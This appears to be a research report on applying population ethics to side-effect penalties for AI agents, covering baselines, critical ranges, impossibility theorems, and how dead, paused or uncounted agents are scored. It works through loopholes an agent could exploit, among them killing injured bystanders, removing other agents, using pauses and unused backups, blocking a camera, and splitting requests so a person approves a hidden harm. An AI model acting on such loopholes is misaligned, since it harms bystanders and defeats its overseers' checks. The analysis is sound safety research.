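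With counterpart matching, creating Amy alone is wrong even when the only alternative is creating Bobby, because it does 99 units of harm. Thornley objects that views with this result depend on how an agent divides up its decisions. Suppose the agent first decides whether to create Amy and later decides whether to create Bobby. If the rule judges each decision separately, creating Amy does no harm, and neither does declining to create Bobby. Splitting one decision into two therefore reduces the counted harm from 99 units to 0.

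If the rule applies to the whole sequence instead, an agent that has created Amy can cancel the penalty of 99 by creating Bobby too. This gives the agent a reason to add a happy newcomer, which the person-affecting rule was meant to prevent, and creating Bobby makes no difference to Amy.

Comparing each new person's welfare with the most they could have had can also discourage harmless additions. In one of Meacham's cases, the agent can create nobody, two people with welfare 5 and 10, or the same two with 6 and 9. Whichever way the agent creates them, one person gets 1 less than they could have had. Meacham's rule counts this as 1 unit of harm, so it requires the agent to create nobody. He thinks this seems wrong only because people revert to assuming the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Thornley replies that every parent of twins is in this position, because any division of time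 and money leaves each twin worse off than a division in that twin's favour.

This penalty can be larger than the one for injuring the bystander. Suppose two new programs share 10 units of memory, each program's value equals its share, and the rule compares each program's value only with what that program could have had. Each could have had all 10 units, so their shortfalls add up to 10 however the agent divides the memory. The penalty for launching both is therefore 10, compared with 8 for injuring the bystander.

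### Miserable newcomers and happy ones

So far, the baseline formula lets an AI agent create suffering for free, because a program launched at −10 is not in $N_0$. Few people would accept that. *Utilitarianism and new generations* (1967), by the philosopher Jan Narveson, argues that the happiness of possible people is no reason to produce them but that their misery would be a reason not to. Philosophers call this pair of claims the procreation asymmetry. A designer can include it by adding a second sum, over the newcomers:

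$$\sum_{i\in N_0}\max\big(0,\;V_i^0-V_i\big)\;+\;\sum_{i\notin N_0}\max\big(0,\;-V_i\big)$$

Under this formula, a newcomer at −10 adds 10 to the penalty, while a newcomer at 1 or 10 adds nothing. With a critical level of 5, an agent that needed extra programs started one at −10 instead of four at 1. Now the penalty is 10 for starting the one at −10 and 0 for starting the four at 1, so the agent starts the four.

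But the zero point of the value scale matters again. If agents lose a point per step, as in the experiments of Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, a newcomer that needs ten more steps would count as a loss of 10, even if it were doing as well as everyone else.

The asymmetry also needs a justification. *Population Ethics* points out that a person-affecting theorist can call a life of suffering bad for the person living it without comparing it to non-existence. By the same reasoning, a happy life would be good for the person living it, and counting both could lead back to the total view.

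Frick (2020), in *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry*, answers that reasons to give people wellbeing are conditional on their existence. He compares this to promising. Someone who makes a promise has a reason to keep it, but being able to keep a promise is not a reason to make one. On this view, the agent has no reason to launch the program, but if it does, it has a reason to prefer 9 to 3. Frick applies a similar principle to the non-identity problem, where someone choosing which of two possible people to create has a reason to create the one who will fare better.

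Philosophers disagree about whether Frick's defence works. Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, consider it more plausible than earlier attempts. *Against Conditional Beneficence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Frick conflates two distinctions between kinds of reasons. Thornley notes that Frick's principle for choosing between possible people gives no guidance once Amy exists, because the only remaining decision is whether to create Bobby.

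Another problem with the asymmetry is that happy lives can never make up for miserable ones. *Population Ethics* describes a world where nearly everyone has an excellent life but a few people have a disease that makes life not worth living. A simple version of the asymmetry favours a world with nobody in it over this one. The 80,000 Hours researcher applies Meacham's rule to a choice about whether to destroy all life on Earth. Bombing the planet does 129 billion units of harm to the 7 billion people alive. Sparing it leads to trillions of happy people and 1 trillion people with a welfare of −1. The rule counts this as 1 trillion units of harm, so it favours the bombing.

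A penalty with a do-nothing baseline avoids this result even with the second sum added. If those people would be born anyway, the baseline already includes them at −1, so the penalty is zero for doing nothing and at least 129 billion for the bombing.

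## Refusing to rank some outcomes with different populations

Almost every rule so far turns an outcome into a number, so it can rank any two outcomes even if they contain different numbers of agents. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) argues that a system that makes high-stakes decisions about people should not use an objective function in the strict sense, meaning one that ranks every pair of outcomes as better, worse or equal. His examples of such systems include autonomous weapons, software that assesses the risk posed by criminal defendants, and systems that divide doctors' time and laboratory tests among patients.

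### A cycle of outcomes

Eckersley relies on impossibility theorems from population ethics, especially one that Gustaf Arrhenius published in 2000. Informally, it shows that any complete ranking of populations has at least one of six unwelcome consequences. Two of them are the repugnant conclusion and a version of the sadistic conclusion. The other four are:

- For any equally happy population, there is a better one of the same size that is less equal and has less happiness in total and on average.
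- One population can be better than another of the same size in which everyone is happier.
- Adding a group of people can be bad when adding a larger and worse-off group would be better.
- No number of excellent new lives can make up for lowering one person from a barely positive life to a slightly negative one.

Eckersley also gives a simpler theorem, by Arrhenius, that four principles cannot all hold. The proof arranges outcomes in a ring. The numbers here are invented.

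| Outcome | Who exists |
|---|---|
| A | 100 people at welfare 90 |
| B | 100 people at 91 and 9,900 at 1 |
| C | 10,000 people at 2 |
| D | 10,000 people at 3 |

B is at least as good as A, because everyone in A gains and the extra people have lives worth living. C is at least as good as B, because it replaces great inequality with equality and has a higher total. D is better than C, because everyone gains. But under the fourth principle, some population of very happy people is at least as good as any population with lives barely worth living. If A is such a population, A is at least as good as D. Together, these comparisons make D better than itself, so no consistent ranking can satisfy all four principles.

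### Partial orders and probabilities

Eckersley's first alternative is a partial order, in which one outcome can be better than, worse than or equal to another, or the two can be unranked. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, describes the usual test for telling unranked options from equal ones, which is to improve one option slightly. If the two were equal, the improved option must now be better than the other, so if it isn't, they were unranked.

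Eckersley proves that at least two of the conflicting principles must be left uncertain, so leaving only one comparison in the ring open isn't enough. Suppose only the comparison between A and D is open. The other three principles still make D better than C, C at least as good as B, and B at least as good as A. D is therefore better than A, which settles the comparison and violates the principle that favoured A. The same reasoning applies to any other single comparison.

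In this ring, the designer could leave A unranked against B and D. The other three outcomes all have the same number of people and keep their order. A critical range from 0 to 5 has this effect.

The second alternative is to give each comparison a probability, such as 70 per cent that A is better than B. This treats the system as uncertain about which complete order is correct. Every complete order violates at least one principle in the ring, so the probabilities of violating each principle add up to at least 1. In a ring of $n$ principles, at least one is therefore violated with probability $1/n$ or more, which means at least 25 per cent when there are four principles.

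### Neutral changes that absorb a harm

Refusing to rank some outcomes with different populations removes the direct reward for changing the headcount. Under a critical range, for instance, the agent gets no reward for adding a program whose value lies within the range.

But such a change can still absorb a harm that comes with it, which is the greedy neutrality mentioned earlier. Broome, in *Climate Change and Population Ethics*, shows this without the critical-range formula. Applied to the bystanders, his argument runs as follows:

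1. Four bystanders have value 10. The agent adds a newcomer with value 1, which is neutral by assumption, so the result is not worse than the start.
2. The agent then lowers one bystander from 10 to 8 and raises the newcomer from 1 to 4. The same five individuals exist, and the total, the average and the lowest value all rise, so this is an improvement.
3. The final outcome is better than one that was not worse than the start, so it can't be worse than the start either.

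Yet the whole change combines a harm to a bystander with a supposedly neutral addition, so intuitively it should be bad.

The critical-range formula also shows how much harm a change can absorb. Suppose the range runs from $c_{\min}$ to $c_{\max}$, and the agent causes a loss of $L$ while adding $k$ newcomers whose value $v$ is within the range. The combined outcome stops being worse than doing nothing once

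$$k\,(v-c_{\min}) > L$$

If the agent instead prevents $k$ agents with value $v$ from coming into existence, the condition is

$$k\,(c_{\max}-v) > L$$

These conditions are worked out here and are not in Broome's paper. Suppose the range runs from 0 to 5 and an injury lowers a bystander's value by 8. Adding three newcomers with value 4 is enough to keep the outcome from being ranked worse, and so is adding 801 idle programs with value 0.01. If such programs are already due to start, cancelling just two of them is enough, because each cancellation raises the score by 4.99 at the top of the range.

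Broome thinks greedy neutrality makes the idea of a neutral range useless for policy. He cites an estimate by Tamma Carleton and colleagues that, in a pessimistic scenario, climate change will cause about 7 million deaths a year by 2100. Climate change will also change how many people are ever born, probably by a large number. If that change is neutral, it could absorb the badness of all those deaths, and climate change would probably count as neutral. Broome finds this absurd and rejects the idea of a neutral range.

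Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the intuition of neutrality*, replies that greediness is an acceptable feature of neutrality. On his account, two outcomes can be unranked because either may permissibly be preferred. A philosopher can accept that without saying that anyone should injure the bystander. An AI agent permitted to do anything that isn't worse than doing nothing can't make that distinction, because its rule permits any outcome that is unranked against doing nothing.

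Broome himself suggests that part of the intuition may still hold as a claim about responsibility. A couple might do nothing wrong by not having a child, even if having one would make the world better. Similarly, a designer could choose not to hold the agent responsible for how many others exist but still penalize it for losses, which is roughly what the person-affecting penalty does.

### Acting when options are unranked

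A partial order doesn't give the designer a single score to add to the task reward, but the designer can use it as a filter. The agent rules out every action that is worse than doing nothing, then takes whichever remaining action earns the most task reward. This forbids even very small harms, which an ordinary penalty would let the agent weigh against its task. The agent still injures the bystander and adds three newcomers, because that combination is unranked against doing nothing and earns 5 units of task reward.

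Eckersley lists several other ways to act, including doing nothing, asking a person, choosing at random and searching harder for a clearly better option. He considers none of them ideal.

Requiring the agent to do nothing whenever an action and inaction are unranked blocks both the three newcomers and the two cancellations. In effect, this rule judges additions at the top of the critical range and cancellations at the bottom, while the permissive filter does the opposite. But the agent can still cause an injury if it also adds one newcomer whose value is above 13, because the combination is better than doing nothing at every level in the range. The rule also stops harmless work, such as a delivery that requires one helper program with value 3. If Broome is right that most policies affect who is born, an agent with wide influence would hardly ever act.

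Asking a person is more flexible, but it takes time. Wang points out that a self-driving car that handed every hard choice back to its driver would defeat its purpose and could be dangerous. Asking makes more sense when choices are infrequent and can be made slowly. Eckersley warns that even then, people often miss important ethical principles and can make a series of decisions with bad results.

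Broome's example can be extended into such a chain. The agent first asks to launch a program with value 1, which is unranked. It then asks to take 2 from a bystander and give the program 3, which is an improvement. Finally, it asks to delete the program, which is also unranked if the software stops counting deleted programs. A person who judges each request separately could reasonably approve all three, even though the only overall change is that one bystander has gone from 10 to 8. To notice this loss, the person would need to see each request compared with the original situation as well as the current one.

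Forcing people to choose between outcomes they cannot compare could weaken an agent's reason to keep asking them. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves that such forced choices make people look irrational to an AI system, because they may choose differently the next time. The proof builds on an earlier result that an AI system has less incentive to defer to someone if it considers that person irrational and is too certain of what they want. A designer can reduce this risk by letting people answer that neither option is better.

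Choosing at random favours neither option, but it still does harm. If the agent flips a coin between doing nothing and the injury with three newcomers, it injures the bystander half the time. If its software lists 99 versions of the injury and one way of doing nothing, and gives each an equal chance, that rises to 99 per cent of the time. Wang thinks it is appropriate to pick arbitrarily between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona, but not between fighting the Nazis and caring for one's mother, the choice facing the student in Jean-Paul Sartre's example.

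An agent can handle some of these cases by comparing each available action with all the others, not only with doing nothing, and rejecting it if another is clearly better. For example, it would reject adding three newcomers and injuring the bystander if it could add the same three without injuring anyone. It can rank these two outcomes because the same individuals exist in both. This method fails when the harm and the addition can't be separated, as in the earlier example of the full server.

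Probabilities don't remove the problem in that case either. If the designer considers every critical level from 0 to 5 equally likely, injuring the bystander and adding three newcomers with value 4 has a 27 per cent chance of being better than doing nothing. The chance rises to 53 per cent with six newcomers and 72 per cent with twenty. Eckersley suggests that a system could take the action most likely to be best if its probability leads by some margin, and otherwise ask for supervision. With a margin of 40 percentage points, the agent would do nothing if it could add only three newcomers, ask if it could add six, and injure the bystander without asking if it could add twenty.

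Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents with uncertain objectives will not try to disempower others unless those others threaten a wide range of objectives. He doesn't prove this, and it would depend on how the agent handles unranked options. Suppose an agent doesn't rank cancelling someone else's program against leaving it running, and chooses between unranked options by task reward. If its task needs the memory the program is using, it will cancel the program.

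### Reasons to keep a complete ranking

A designer could instead accept one of the unwelcome consequences. Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears (2020), in *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?*, list several philosophers who accept the repugnant conclusion, including R. M. Hare, Michael Huemer and Torbjörn Tännsjö. But they note that other impossibility theorems need only a weaker principle, which rules out the "Very Repugnant Conclusion" that an excellent population can be worse than one containing any number of terrible lives, if the second also contains enough lives barely worth living. Eckersley argues that building any of these consequences into a system would be irresponsible while experts are so uncertain and there is no political consensus. However, a complete rule gives a designer definite incentives to test, while the incentives under a partial order also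 depend on how the agent chooses between unranked options.

Another approach is to learn the ranking from people's choices. Eckersley replies that a learned ranking must still violate one of the principles if it is a complete order. People's answers to a series of pairwise questions would contain the same conflicts. He adds that pooling existing people's preferences may already commit a system to a more person-affecting view, since future people can't contribute any.

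Wang also doubts that people's choices reveal enough about their preferences. Someone who picks Lisbon may prefer it, may have picked arbitrarily, or may have formed a preference only after further thought, and the data would be the same in each case. Adding an "incommensurable" answer would help only if respondents could distinguish it from being unsure or indifferent. Wang suggests giving an agent several reward models with slightly different weights and treating a choice as hard when the models rank the options differently. Two models with critical levels of 0 and 5 would leave the same outcomes unranked as the critical range does in these examples, so Wang's proposal could have the same problem with greedy neutrality. Wang has not tested whether the proposal is technically feasible.

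Another objection is that practical choices may rarely depend on population theory. Eckersley considers a version of this objection for today's AI systems, whose effects are mostly small, and replies that small decisions by bureaucracies and decision-support software already involve the same conflicts. Arrhenius and colleagues give two more detailed arguments about climate policy.

Their first point is that different theories may recommend the same policy. They consider investment in the education and wellbeing of girls in developing countries. In the example, this investment improves lives now, speeds up development and reduces climate change. Some women choose to have fewer children, so fewer people are born this century, but the lower risk from climate change raises the expected number of future people by more than this reduction. Average and total wellbeing both rise, so a government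 doesn't need to choose between them.

The second argument is that real policies involve limited numbers of people. Arrhenius's 2000 theorem assumes that populations can be any size. Arrhenius and colleagues restrict most of the theorem's principles to populations below some enormous limit, such as $10^{80}$, an estimate of the number of atoms in the universe. They prove that a complete ranking can satisfy these restricted principles and still avoid the original repugnant conclusion.

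They conclude that scepticism and paralysis about climate policy are not yet warranted, though they don't claim to have settled the matter. There may be no policy that every theory favours. Someone might also prove new impossibility theorems that hold within the limit. With room for $10^{58}$ people, for instance, a total view could still prefer $10^{58}$ lives barely worth living to $10^{56}$ lives that are each nearly 100 times better.

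Neither argument carries over easily to a side-effect penalty. The proof of the second uses rankings that add up wellbeing in the ordinary way below the limit. On any real server, such a ranking would be the plain sum of values, which rewards an agent for adding contented programs. Arrhenius and colleagues make an exception to the first argument for non-human animals, because changing conditions may affect their numbers much more than their average wellbeing, and averages and totals may then favour very different policies. Programs could be an even clearer exception, since an agent may be able to start a thousand of them without changing how well any of them runs.

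## Whether ceasing to exist counts as a loss

Under nearly every rule so far, whether an acting agent gains by removing an injured bystander depends on what the software records for the bystander afterward. A designer has four main options: to drop the missing agent from the calculation, give it a value of zero, keep its last value, or penalize the acting agent by the whole value the missing agent would have had in the baseline.

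The table applies these options to the four bystanders, each of whom has a value of 10 in the baseline. The acting agent removes either a bystander it has just injured, whose value had fallen to 2, or one it has not injured.

| What happens, and what the software does | Total loss | Average loss | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injured, not removed | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Injured and removed: entry dropped | 0 | 0 | 10 |
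| Injured and removed: last value held | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Injured and removed: value zero, or whole value charged | 10 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Unharmed and removed: entry dropped, or last value held | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Unharmed and removed: value zero, or whole value charged | 10 | 2.5 | 0 |

Dropping the entry removes the penalty under all three rules. Holding the last value keeps the penalty for the injury but adds none for the removal itself. If a bystander blocks a doorway, and the acting agent can either push past and injure them or kill them instantly, it gets a smaller penalty by killing them.

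Assigning the bystander a value of zero gives the same result here as penalizing the agent for the loss of their whole value, because someone who loses all of 10 is left with 0. But assigning a zero uses whatever zero the reward scale happens to have, while penalizing the whole loss requires the designer to decide first what the bystander would have gained by continuing to exist.

A worst-off rule can also stop protecting the other bystanders once one has died. If the dead bystander's entry stays at 0, it remains the lowest value, so the acting agent can cut the other three from 10 to 1 without changing the score. This happens even if the bystander died of a heart attack. Scoring the largest loss against a do-nothing baseline fixes the heart attack case, but an agent that has killed one person could still injure the rest without increasing the penalty.

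Engineers who train teams of AI agents already need a substitute for agents that vanish partway through. In *On the Use and Misuse of Absorbing States in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Cohen, Teng and colleagues (2021) describe the usual method, which is to keep the agent in an absorbing state, one it can never leave, until the whole team has finished. In a small test, they trained a neural network to average up to ten numbers between 0.25 and 0.75, with a placeholder for each missing number. Placeholders of 0, 1 and −1 worked, though the network learned more slowly when more numbers could be missing. A placeholder of 0.4 did not work, because the network could not tell it from a real number. Holding a bystander's last value has a similar defect, since a recorded value of 2 could mean that the bystander is injured or that they are dead.

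Cohen and colleagues prefer to leave missing agents out of the network's input. This suits their setting because the whole team shares one reward, so leaving an agent out doesn't hide any individual's loss. If a designer used the same method to calculate a side-effect penalty, the penalty would omit the harm to the missing agent.

### The Craft World experiment

In reinforcement learning, a likely default is to assign an absent agent a value of zero. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues define a terminal state in the usual way, as one that an agent can never leave and that gives it no further reward. Whether zero counts as a loss depends on the rewards the agent would otherwise get, which are negative in their experiments.

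In one experiment, two agents start in the top-left corner of Craft World, a grid inspired by Minecraft, and act at the same time. Each has to collect wood, a hammer and a key, make a box in the factory, and leave. There is only one key, which an agent can put down in either of two places. Agents lose a point per step, and the second agent loses another 100 points if it can't finish because the key is gone.

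The second agent follows a fixed policy. It picks up the key if it can, then the hammer and the wood, and it returns the key after making its box. If it needs the key and the key is missing, it waits at one of the two places. Only the acting agent learns. Its score at each step is its own reward plus the second agent's reward multiplied by a caring coefficient, $\alpha_2$. It learned three policies, depending on the coefficient.

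| Caring coefficient | What the acting agent does | Its own return | Second agent's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| Between 1/90 and 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Lets the second agent use the key first | −33 | −25 |

The first threshold is so low because the acting agent loses one point by returning the key, while the second agent is saved from losing 90. So far the method works as its designers intended, and a more caring agent behaves more considerately.

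The experiment gave the acting agent no way to remove the second agent. Suppose it could do so at the start, and the software then scored the absent agent at zero. The acting agent could take its selfish route and score −24, with nothing subtracted for the second agent. The figures below were calculated for this report from the published returns.

| Caring coefficient | Best score with the second agent present | Score after removal | Most it would pay for removal |
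|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | −24.6 | −24 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | −41.5 | −24 | 17.5 |
| 2 | −83 | −24 | 59 |
| 10 | −283 | −24 | 259 |

At a coefficient of 0.5, the acting agent gives up 1 point to return the key, but it would give up as many as 17.5 points to remove the agent who needs it. The more weight it puts on the other agent's returns, the more points it would give up to remove that agent. Dropping the second agent from the sum would have the same effect, since a missing term also adds zero.

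A designer can prevent this by deliberately choosing an absent agent's score. If that score is −123, the same as the second agent gets when it is locked out of the factory, removing the second agent doesn't raise the acting agent's score at any coefficient.

### Where zero lies

The effect of the zero point is clearest in work on an agent's own death. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study AIXI, a theoretical agent that can learn any computable environment but that no real computer could run. The probabilities AIXI assigns to everything it might perceive next can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies, meaning that it no longer perceives or acts.

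"Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence" defines death as the point after which an agent receives no more observations or rewards. It proves that an agent maximising its expected reward treats death as a permanent state with a reward of 0, even though nobody has programmed that zero into the agent. If the agent knows its environment, it avoids certain death when rewards are never negative and some action has a value other than zero. It seeks death when all rewards are negative. Death is therefore the worst possible outcome when rewards range from 0 to 1, and the best when they range from −1 to 0.

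Adding the same number to every reward doesn't normally change what such an agent does, but it matters here because the reward for death stays at 0 while the other rewards change.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example with two actions. The safe action earns a reward of 1 each time. The risky action earns 2 but has a 50% chance of ending everything before the agent gets the reward. If each reward counts half as much as the one before, always choosing the safe action has a value of 1 and always choosing the risky action has a value of 2/3.

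Subtracting 3 from every reward, a step not in their paper, gives the safe action a value of −2 and the risky one −1/3, so the agent takes the risk. Without any chance of death, the risky action would have had a value of 2 before the subtraction and −1 after it. The chance of death therefore lowers the risky action's value before the subtraction and raises it afterwards.

Martin and colleagues prove nothing about an agent's attitude to the deaths of others, but the incentive to get rid of the second agent in Craft World has the same cause. Making the second agent's rewards positive would remove that incentive, but it would also give the acting agent a reason to keep the second agent in the grid for longer than its task required.

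Martin and colleagues suggest that negative rewards could serve as a safeguard, because an agent with such rewards would destroy itself once it became capable of it. If its objective also included other agents' negative rewards, and assigned zero to any agent that no longer existed, it would have a reason to destroy them too.

Wyeth and Hutter question whether the missing probability should be interpreted as death. They know of no strong arguments that it tends to match a real chance of dying, and they find it equally natural to treat it as ignorance about what comes next. Their doubts are about AIXI's beliefs and don't address what happens when a designer scores absence as zero. They also replace rewards with a general utility function. Anyone who interprets the missing probability as death must then specify how good it is for a history to stop at each point, whereas a reward scale sets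 this value by default.

### Those alive now and everyone who ever lives

A penalty can count only the agents alive when the software calculates it, or everyone who ever lives. If it counts only those alive now, killing someone removes them from the sum. If it counts whole lives, as the critical-level formulas of Blackorby and colleagues do, killing someone shortens their life but leaves them in the sum.

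Suppose four bystanders have each had 30 units of wellbeing and can expect 10 more. Injuring one so that they can expect only 2 more lowers the average future wellbeing of those alive from 10 to 8, and killing the victim raises it back to 10. The average over whole lives falls from 40 to 38 with the injury and then to 37.5 with the death, because it still includes the victim's 30 units.

With a sum over a fixed set of lives, the designer doesn't need to know the 30 units a bystander has already had, because they appear in every option and cancel out. They don't cancel under a worst-off rule, which ranks options by the lowest lifetime total. Suppose a fifth agent is a program launched yesterday, with 2 units behind it and 10 to come, so its whole life is worth 12. If the acting agent kills a bystander, that bystander's life ends at 30 and the lowest total is still 12. A worst-off rule for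 whole lives would therefore give no protection to anyone who had already had a reasonably good life.

### Deprivation and the Epicurean denial

Comparing whole lives fits the deprivation account of why death is bad. As the philosopher Matthew McClure describes it, dying sometimes prevents people from having wellbeing they would otherwise have had, and missing it is bad for them. A side-effect penalty based on this account would penalize the agent for the whole value the bystander would have had in the baseline.

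Perhaps the most influential argument that death does not harm the person who dies comes from Epicurus's *Letter to Menoeceus*. Epicurus argues that death "is nothing to us" because good and evil require awareness, and death ends all awareness. He adds that death has not come while a person exists, and that the person no longer exists once it has come.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002, substantially revised July 2026) sets out the argument that being dead is neither good nor bad for the person who has died. The argument assumes that only pleasant and painful experiences are good or bad in themselves, and that anything else is good or bad for someone only if it causes them to have such experiences. It then adds that being dead is not an experience and causes none. The argument does not show that a painful process of dying is harmless.

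Thomas Nagel replies that an event can also be bad for someone because of what it prevents. A general anaesthetic is good for a surgical patient because it prevents pain, even if it brings no pleasure. Similarly, it would be bad for someone if it made them sleep through a joyful occasion. Other philosophers reject the premise about experience. If having a desire go unfulfilled is bad for someone even when they don't notice, then death can harm a person who wanted to go on living.

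Broome (2008), in *What is your life worth?*, agrees with Epicurus that there is no time at which death harms a person, but denies that death is therefore harmless. Rubio (2021) argues that the deprivation account has a flaw that extends to every view on which death is bad only for what it causes or prevents, and he finds the main alternatives inadequate too.

Applied to a penalty, the Epicurean view comes closest to dropping the dead person's entry. The injured bystander's value fell from 10 to 2 because they could expect a worse future. If they die at once, they never experience that future, so an Epicurean would find little to penalize beyond the pain of the injury. An acting agent that followed this view would have a reason to kill anyone it had hurt.

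The deprivation account avoids that result, but its penalty for killing depends on how much value the victim had left to lose. Suppose someone else has injured a bystander, whose value is now 2. With a weight of 1, the penalty for killing them is only 2, so the agent would do it for 5 units of task reward, though it would not kill a healthy bystander for the same reward. A designer who finds this unacceptable could add a fixed penalty for every death the agent causes, large enough to outweigh any task reward. That penalty would not depend on where the value scale's zero is set, but it would require a definition of death.

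### Replacing one agent with another

If death is bad only because wellbeing is lost, a new agent might be able to replace that wellbeing. In the National Humanities Center's *Taking Life* (2011), the philosopher Peter Singer calls this the replaceability argument. People use it to defend eating meat, arguing that another animal makes up for the loss to the one killed if its life is as pleasant as the rest of the first animal's life would have been. Whether a utilitarian should accept this argument depends on whose good counts, and the total view supports it.

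As an earlier table showed, the total of the values is unchanged if one of the four bystanders dies and an equally well-off newcomer arrives. The total is the same whether the software drops the dead bystander or scores them at zero. The average value returns to 10 if the software drops the dead bystander, but falls to 8 if their zero is included. A total of losses stays at 10 however many newcomers arrive, as long as the software keeps the dead bystander's entry.

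According to a summary of Persson's *Peter Singer on why persons are irreplaceable* (1995), Singer once tentatively suggested applying the total view to sentient beings who are not self-conscious, and a "prior existence" view, which counts only those who already exist, to those who are. He dropped the suggestion in the second edition of *Practical Ethics*. A designer could still use the same structure, adding up values for simple programs and losses for people. The acting agent could then replace one simple program with another just as good, but could never make up for killing a person.

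Singer later defended the difference by arguing that killing a being with preferences about its own future creates a debit. In a National Humanities Center discussion (2011), he says that creating another being with an equally good life does not cancel the debit, though he allows that credits can outweigh debits. *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?* argues that this debit view is untenable.

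*Against Animal Replaceability* traces the problem to the assumption that the new life is a consequence of the killing, rather than to the total view. A new life can make up for a killing only if it is a consequence of that killing, but a farmer who kills one animal must do something else to produce the next. The article argues that what follows from a sequence of actions is not a consequence of each action on its own. Calculating a penalty separately for each action would not be enough to apply this restriction, because a deletion at −10 and a launch at +10 still cancel over an episode. The designer would also have to prevent credit for one action from offsetting the penalty for another. Even then, a single command that overwrites one program with another might avoid a net penalty, since the new program would be a direct consequence of that command.

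*The Replaceability Argument in the Ethics of Animal Husbandry* describes two ways a good life could make up for an early death. The animal itself may be better off with a short, happy life than with none, or the benefit to the world may outweigh the harm to the animals that die. The first applies naturally to an AI agent that launches helper programs and deletes them when the job is done. If the agent's side effects are measured against a baseline in which it does nothing from the beginning, it receives no penalty for this, because the helpers never exist in that baseline. If the baseline instead resets at every step, the agent is penalized by the full value of each helper at the moment of deletion. It would then have a reason to leave finished programs running, or to avoid launching them at all.

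### Deaths the acting agent did not cause

A bystander may also die of an illness unrelated to the agent. If the baseline is the starting state and the software scores the dead at zero, the penalty rises by 10. The agent then has a reason to prevent deaths from any cause. This sounds attractive when the bystanders are people, but when they are programs, it gives the agent a reason to stop users from closing ones they no longer want.

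If the baseline assumes the agent does nothing from the beginning, the bystander dies in the baseline too, so their death counts as no loss and incurs no penalty. But suppose the agent gives them medicine and they recover to a value of 10. Their baseline value is still 0, so the agent can then injure them, reducing their value to 2, without a penalty. If the do-nothing baseline instead resets at each step, injuring them is penalised once they have recovered. Neither baseline penalises an agent that could have given the medicine but didn't.

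The agent may also misjudge which deaths it causes. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI becomes more confident that its environment is safe each time it survives a real risk, because only its own death would prove it wrong, and it cannot learn from that. An AI agent can observe other people's deaths, so it can avoid this mistake about them. But if its software deletes the records of people who have died, it learns only from survivors, and a procedure that kills one patient in a hundred would look perfectly safe.

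### Paused, deleted and restorable software

Law and medicine usually make it clear whether a person has died, but it is less clear whether a stopped program has. The closest guide is the set of distinctions the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws for organisms. A frozen embryo has stopped all or nearly all of its vital activities, but it is not dead, because warming it can start them again. The entry calls the embryo viable but not vital, and calls restarting it revival. It contrasts this with an imaginary machine that takes a person apart, stores the atoms, and later puts them back together. The person is not alive while in storage, so the machine restores a life that had ended, and it is far from obvious that the same person returns.

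By analogy, a paused program whose memory is intact resembles the frozen embryo. A program that someone has deleted, but could rebuild from a backup, is closer to the person in storage. A program deleted without a backup is dead on any of these views. (The entry also discusses amoebas, which may cease to exist without dying when they split. Copies of a program that run at the same time raise a similar question.)

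If a rule penalized the acting agent only for programs that have ceased to exist, the agent could easily avoid the penalty. Instead of deleting a program, it could pause it and never resume it. If restorable programs also count as existing, it could delete the program and keep a backup that nobody will ever use. Holding the last value has the same weakness, because the paused program would keep its value of 10 indefinitely.

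The designer can calculate the program's expected future reward without having to decide whether the program still exists. Suppose the program has a value of 10 and each step of delay reduces the value of later rewards by 1 per cent. A pause of 100 steps lowers its value to about 3.7, a loss of 6.3. If there is only an even chance that anyone will resume it after the pause, its value is about 1.8. If nobody ever will, its value is 0 and the loss is 10, the same as for deletion.

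Setting the right penalty for stopping a program requires an honest estimate of whether it will run again, and the agent that stopped it may be the one that decides whether it does. The agent could promise to resume the program, receive a small penalty, and then break the promise. A comparison at the end of the episode with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the start would reveal the whole loss, but only if the software still had an entry for the program.

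Discounting may also overstate the harm of a pause. A program that resumes where it stopped may not have noticed the interval. Without discounting, it has lost nothing over its whole life unless the pause made it miss something it needed to do. A program restored from last week's backup, however, lacks everything learned since then. If a person continues to exist as long as enough of their psychology does, the restored program could still be the original with a gap in its memory, and the designer would penalize the loss of that week. If identity requires continuous physical existence, the original is gone and the restored program is a new one, so the designer would penalize the loss of the original's whole remaining value.

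## Who is on the list, and incentives to leave agents off it

An agent that still exists but is missing from the counted set can be harmed repeatedly without changing the penalty, whereas an agent that has ceased to exist can no longer be harmed.

An agent can go uncounted because the designer never thought of it. A household robot's list might include the family but not the neighbour on the other side of the wall it drills into. The designer's definition can also exclude an agent, such as the family's dog when the penalty covers only people. The acting agent can also cause the omission through its own actions. If the software counts only the people a hall camera recognizes, and the robot parks in front of the camera, the people it blocks from view are no longer counted.

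Only the robot at the camera has an incentive to leave anyone out. The neighbour and the dog are uncounted whatever the robot does, so it gains nothing by excluding them, though it may well harm them if that helps its task. The designer decided who matters by excluding them, perhaps without noticing.

### Standing

In law, people have standing if they are entitled to bring a case or take part in one. In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2020) applies the term to AI systems that act on the combined ethical views of a society. A person has standing if the system includes their views. Baum distinguishes standing from measurement, which is how the system finds out people's views, and from aggregation, which is how it combines them. He adds that the question of who has standing also arises for a system that counts welfare instead of views, for instance when deciding whether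 to include future generations. For a side-effect penalty, having standing means being in the counted set.

One of his examples is a self-driving car that learns to drive from its occupants. They want to arrive sooner, while almost everyone else would benefit if the car used less energy. Even if the car measured its occupants' views accurately and combined them fairly, it would still ignore everyone outside it.

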